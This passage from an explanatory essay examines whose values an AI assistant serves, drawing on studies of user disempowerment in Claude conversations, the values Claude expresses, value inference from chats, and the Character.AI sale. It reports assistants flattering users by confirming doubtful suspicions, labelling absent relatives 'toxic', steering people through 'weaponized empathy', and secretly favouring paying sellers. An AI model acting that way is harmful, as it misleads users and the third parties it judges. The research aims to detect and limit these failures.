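The experiment was also not quite a loop, because different people took part at each stage and the network stayed fixed while the last group worked with it. In the two-party arithmetic, $b$ was zero during that stage, and people moved toward the network. Nobody retrained the network on the newly biased answers to see whether its bias would grow further. Judging faces also differs from holding a value, because the task had a right answer that careful participants could in principle have found.

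### People who know that an AI is learning from them

The models above treat people as passive teachers whose behaviour an assistant records. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) shows that people behave differently when they know an AI is learning from them. In five studies, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Some participants heard that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

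These participants were more likely to reject unfair offers, even though doing so cost them money. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the five studies had roughly 200 to 300 participants each and involved sums of $1 to $6. Because these sums were small, people might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them much more, such as a month's rent.

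This makes it harder to learn someone's values from what she does. An AI trained on these decisions would conclude that people insist on fairness more than they usually do. That conclusion might be distorted, or it might be closer to what they value, because people often act worse than they think they should. The assistance games described earlier predict that people will teach in this way. A robot can allow for this if it expects to be taught, but it will misread the person if it takes every action at face value.

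The participants also kept rejecting unfair offers after they learned that their decisions no longer trained anything. Ho, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM that the shift was habitual. If the same happens over years, people could change by trying to set a good example. Alice might be more patient with her family because she has spent months showing her assistant how she wants it to write to them. The equations above don't include this influence, because she moves toward the assistant she hopes to have rather than the one she has. The studies don't show whether the habit extended beyond the game or lasted more than a short time.

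### A missing experiment

Hardly anyone has observed both parties changing over a long period. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on AI that adapts to people and found mutual adaptation in only 7. Neither party adapted at all in 23 of the 50, and only 11 followed people beyond a single episode. They chose the works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. The works mostly concern how well people and AI perform tasks together, and research on values is probably even scarcer.

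A direct test would randomly assign people to assistants that either keep learning about them or stop after the first week. Both should start with the same mild slant on some value, so that researchers know which direction of change to look for. Every month, researchers would measure the person's values with the assistant switched off, and the assistant's values by giving it standard dilemmas with that person's stored memories loaded. The two-party arithmetic predicts that people whose assistants stop learning will move further toward the slant. The argument from echoes predicts that people whose assistants keep learning will move less but become more certain of their views and less responsive to good arguments against them. If neither pattern appeared after a year or two, both models would be missing something more important than what they include.

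## Whose values the partnership ends up serving

Even if Alice and her assistant adapted to each other until they agreed on everything, their partnership might not serve her. A developer trained the assistant, and an employer or advertiser may be paying for it, so other people's values can shape what it does for her.

Suppose Alice hasn't spoken to her brother Paul since they quarrelled four years ago over their mother's care. One evening he texts to ask if they can talk. She is furious and tells her AI assistant to write a reply. The reply depends on whose values the assistant follows.

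| Whose values decide | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Alice tonight | "You had four years. Don't write to me again." |
| Alice on reflection | "I'm not ready to talk, but I'm glad you wrote." |
| The assistant's trained character | "Thank you for reaching out. I'm open to talking if we can both respect some boundaries." |
| The developer | A bland reply that nobody could complain about, with an offer to help Alice answer whatever Paul says next |
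| An advertiser who pays for the service | A friendly reply, with a suggestion that she send Paul a gift hamper |

Reflection wouldn't necessarily make Alice kinder. If Paul stole from their mother, she might decide after a month that her angry reply was right. The parties' interests can also coincide. If Alice pays for the assistant herself, a developer that wants her to renew has a reason to serve her well. The reply alone rarely shows whose values produced it, because a mild message could come from Alice's considered view, the assistant's training or a company's fear of complaints.

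### Handing over judgements and decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were losing control of their beliefs, judgements or actions. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they wrote the paper.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions conflict with her values. Any of these could happen to Alice. The assistant might convince her that Paul only wants money, when he doesn't. It might lead her to think that self-respect requires cutting off difficult relatives, though she has always believed in forgiving family. Or she might want to forgive him but be too tired to write, and send a draft by the assistant that he reads as a rejection.

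Deferring to someone or losing a skill doesn't meet the definition by itself. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars can still live by her values. "Inauthentic" is the hardest part of the definition to apply because it requires comparing a judgement with values the person already has. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves. But if Ammann is right that people also form values through experience, Alice may not yet have a settled view of forgiveness for her judgement to contradict.

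The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, but may use that power just as the patient would want. They looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed doubtful beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions that depended on their values. A user who said she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance would be a severe case.

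The conversations came from one week in December 2025, and language models classified them to protect privacy. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases among them. The exact rates are uncertain. In a check, more than 95% of the classifications were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could meet that standard while often mistaking moderate cases for severe ones.

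The rate also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture, and below 1% on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. At the 8% rate, someone who discusses her relationships with Claude once a week would have about four conversations with this potential a year, though a minority of users may account for most of them.

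Claude confirmed users' suspicions more often than it invented falsehoods, and those suspicions were often about what another person thought or felt. When users left moral judgements to Claude, it called people in their lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users whether to end a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. Claude had usually heard only one side, so someone in Paul's position had no chance to correct it.

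### What potential can and can't show

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had been realised. Users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. In many of the latter conversations, the user had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical reaction. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but they could detect it only if a user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation.

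Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people may regret a message later and never tell the assistant. But wrongly flagged conversations could make the figures too high. A rate of 0.018% amounts to about 270 conversations, and wrongly flagging just one conversation in 10,000 would account for more than half of them. The study is good evidence that such cases occur, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

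Potential measures how often an assistant is in a position to replace someone's judgement, and on which subjects, but not whether it does. Alice might ask for a complete message because she knows exactly what she wants to tell Paul and hates writing. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether people who hand over one message keep doing so. Potential was more common among users who were vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. Any of these could deepen over years, but only following the same people would show whether they do. The researchers recommend interviews, studies across many sessions and randomised trials.

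The researchers looked for a trend over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, but this explains only part of the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, though the increase took place over several months. The researchers don't settle on a cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people rated conversations to complain about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample.

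### When users approve

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether through distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where there were signs of actual disempowerment, ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their judgements or actions had gone against their values. Part of that difference comes from the method, since the researchers often identified the second group by their regret. Still, it makes sense that someone who holds a false belief doesn't know to complain about it. A developer who relied on ratings might learn that Alice regretted her message to Paul, but not that she was wrong about his motives.

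Whether this matters for an assistant's training depends on how the developer uses approval. Earlier experiments showed that training directly on users' approval can teach a model to exploit the users who are easiest to please. Developers often first train a separate preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, the selected answers should have been disempowering more often as the sets grew.

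The share hardly changed. So this preference model lacked the bias that users' raw ratings suggest, but training on it wouldn't do much to correct the problem either. The test relied on another model to judge which replies were disempowering. That model sometimes judged identical advice differently if a reply added a phrase such as "but you know best", even though the phrase would be unlikely to stop Alice from sending the message.

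### The values that assistants express

Even when Alice keeps control of the decision, the assistant's trained character can affect the advice she gets. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues catalogued the values Claude expressed in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide a reply. For example, if a user complained that her job didn't suit her and Claude suggested reshaping the role, that could count as valuing personal agency.

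Claude expressed 3,307 values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. These values mostly concern how to do a job well, and an assistant with no others would write whatever reply Alice asked for. Other values depended on the subject. For example, Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when people wanted relationship advice, much as its trained character might in a reply to Paul. That may be good advice for many families, but an assistant gives similar advice to a very large number of people, including those who think that family comes before boundaries. Chatbots built to argue from one moral theory have moved their users toward that theory.

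Claude often mirrored users' stated values, for instance answering "authenticity" with "authenticity". It tended to oppose values such as deception by invoking honesty. On personal wellbeing and relationships, it typically reframed what people said, acknowledging their concern and offering another way to see it. It strongly resisted users in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when a request probably broke Anthropic's rules. On this evidence, Claude would be more likely to suggest a gentler reply to Paul than to refuse to write the angry one.

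An assistant that mirrors its user's values could be serving those values, flattering her, or simply doing the task, since someone who wants an authentic wedding speech needs help to sound authentic. These explanations are hard to separate because Huang and colleagues counted values that Claude implied but, for privacy, counted users' values only when users stated them, and users stated none in 54.9% of the conversations. The study therefore can't show how often Claude served or overrode values that users didn't state. It also covers models that Anthropic has since replaced.

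### Inferring what a person values

To serve a person's unspoken values, an assistant would have to infer them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people to chat for about a month with a companion called Day, built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages. They also answered Schwartz's 57-question survey of values, and a language model then answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats.

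The model gave the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random would land within a point of each other 44% of the time, which makes the second figure less impressive. For the value of freedom to develop one's own ideas, 74.6% of the model's answers were within a point, but agreement beyond chance was almost zero. If nearly everyone rates a value highly, a model can get close without any information about the individual.

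The model consistently overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. An assistant that drafted Alice's reply from such a profile might give too little weight to what she thinks she owes her family. Other errors came from thin evidence. For example, the model took one participant's mention of a cheap kebab as evidence that he cared little about wealth.

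The model could also change what people thought of themselves. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2 because he had never discussed the subject. After reading its explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. If the model was wrong, an assistant that treats his new answer as confirmation would be counting its own mistake as evidence about him.

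In a blind comparison, 5 of the 20 participants thought the model's chart of their values represented them better than the one based on their survey answers, in some cases because they had misread the survey questions. By the end, 13 believed that AI can understand human values, but 17 worried about companies building such profiles. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or steer them. An assistant that knows how much Alice misses her brother could use that knowledge to write a better reply or to sell her the hamper. The participants were all in their twenties and the researchers found them through their own networks, so their reactions may not be typical.

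### Who can change the anchor

A constitution can keep an assistant's values steady, but the developer writes it and can amend it without asking Alice. Other companies can then add their own instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a published specification under which a model obeys the platform first, then the business that built the product, and then the user. There are good reasons for this order. For example, a school that offers a homework tutor should be able to stop pupils from using it for other purposes.

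Users often can't see these instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant with secret instructions to favour certain sellers, even when another has a lower price. The customer gets what she asked for and may be satisfied, but the assistant has worked partly for the company that deployed it.

Control can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI lets people create AI characters and talk to them, often as friends, partners or therapists. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the company's platform, at more than $32 million. The buyer would get the brand, the apps and the AI models, along with the accounts, characters and chat histories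 of users aged 18 and over. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

If the sale goes through, an adult user could keep talking to the same character, with their old conversations preserved, while a different company decides how to train it. Users have had little chance to find out who that company is. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Smirks and Pangs was incorporated one day before Character.AI named it as a bidder. Character.AI revealed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind Smirks and Pangs only after a judge made disclosure a condition of the bid.

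Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards. But the contract signed on 16 November, when the bid was $10 million, didn't commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale closed, and Character.AI's own promises about privacy and users' consent would lapse at that point (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to move without fresh consent. The final terms may be better, since the price has more than tripled and the company has announced that minors' data won't transfer.

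Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." No chatbot could guarantee that, because its owner could sell the conversations. A sale can still be better for users than closure, in which they would lose their characters, and there is no evidence that the buyer plans to change how the characters behave. But if it did, users could only accept the change or leave.

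### A duty of loyalty

The law requires fiduciaries, such as trustees and guardians, to put another person's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI has no such duty to its users, and proposes that an assistant with a conflict of interest should have to disclose it, eliminate it or decline to help. If the assistant disclosed the conflict, Alice would at least know that the hamper company had paid for the suggestion.

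*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) puts the duty of loyalty on developers, which seems right. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that this duty exists to stop human agents from exploiting their position, and that legal scholars reject the idea that AI agents act out of self-interest. Companies, however, do have interests of their own. Under the proposal, a developer could still profit but couldn't make a commercial choice that "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". That wording may be too weak. Most features that keep people talking also give them something they enjoy, so a developer could nearly always argue that the trade wasn't exclusive.

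Loyalty to Alice also doesn't settle which version of Alice the assistant should serve. A fiduciary must act in someone's best interests, so a court might have to decide whether reconciling with Paul was good for her, which many people would consider none of a court's business. A narrower duty that covered only conflicts of interest would be easier to enforce, because an undisclosed payment is much easier to prove than a failure to understand someone's deeper values.

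The more serious worry is that a loyal assistant may serve its user at other people's expense. Suppose Alice wants Paul to give up his share of their mother's house, and asks her assistant for a reply that plays on his guilt. This may be legal. *AI Agents and the Law* proposes that developers train agents to be loyal except where their actions break the law, so on that view the assistant should probably write the message. If Paul has a loyal assistant too, each sibling may receive expertly written pressure from the other, and they may end up further apart than if they had written clumsy messages themselves.

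*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* proposes combining loyalty with protections against harm to society. *AI Agents and the Law* objects that a developer's definition of harm can interfere with loyalty. That objection is fair when "harmlessness" protects the developer's reputation or business partners, but much less persuasive when the rule protects Paul, who has no say in what Alice's assistant writes to him. An assistant could refuse to manipulate him and still help Alice explain why she thinks the house should be hers.

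### Records that users control

Yun and colleagues argue that a system that infers people's values should make its inferences visible, limited and revocable. Alice could see that her assistant has inferred she cares little about tradition, read the messages behind the inference and correct it. In a stronger version, she would keep the record herself and lend it to whichever assistant she uses. If an assistant's provider went bankrupt, it would then have less of her data to sell, provided it hadn't kept a copy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values might be less likely to distort them.

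Such a record could preserve a passing mood as a lasting trait, like an assistant's stored memories, as Yun and colleagues warn. Alice's might include "wants nothing to do with Paul" because she said so on the night he texted. Entries could expire unless she renewed them, though few people would bother to review a long list every year.

The record would also contain information about other people. Participants told Day about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits, and neither the mother nor the roommate had agreed to this. Alice can delete what her assistant has inferred about her, but Paul doesn't know that it has a description of him. The record also doesn't let Alice control how the assistant uses it. A developer could follow it, ignore it, or use it to find out what would persuade her, so it would work best alongside a duty of loyalty.

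### A public say in the constitution

Developers could also let the public help decide what a constitution contains, and some evidence suggests this would change the result. Yun and colleagues cite a survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which AI practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important overall than other respondents did. Practitioners emphasized fairness more, while the general public prioritized safety, privacy and performance. A constitution that reflects only its authors' priorities may therefore differ from what most users would choose.

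But a majority can be wrong about what suits Alice. If most people think that adults owe their siblings forgiveness, an AI with a constitution based on their views could push her to forgive a brother who mistreated her. Consultation also leaves power with the developer, which chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The developer has more reason to listen while it needs the public as customers and workers, and AI could reduce that need.

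Public officials can apply pressure that a consultation can't. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They objected on privacy grounds, not over the characters' values. Rules made before any sale could require a new owner to tell users before changing how an assistant behaves, and to let them take their records elsewhere.

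A public process seems best suited to setting limits that protect people outside the conversation, for example on whether an assistant may exploit a relative's guilt. It has much less right to decide whether Alice should forgive her brother.
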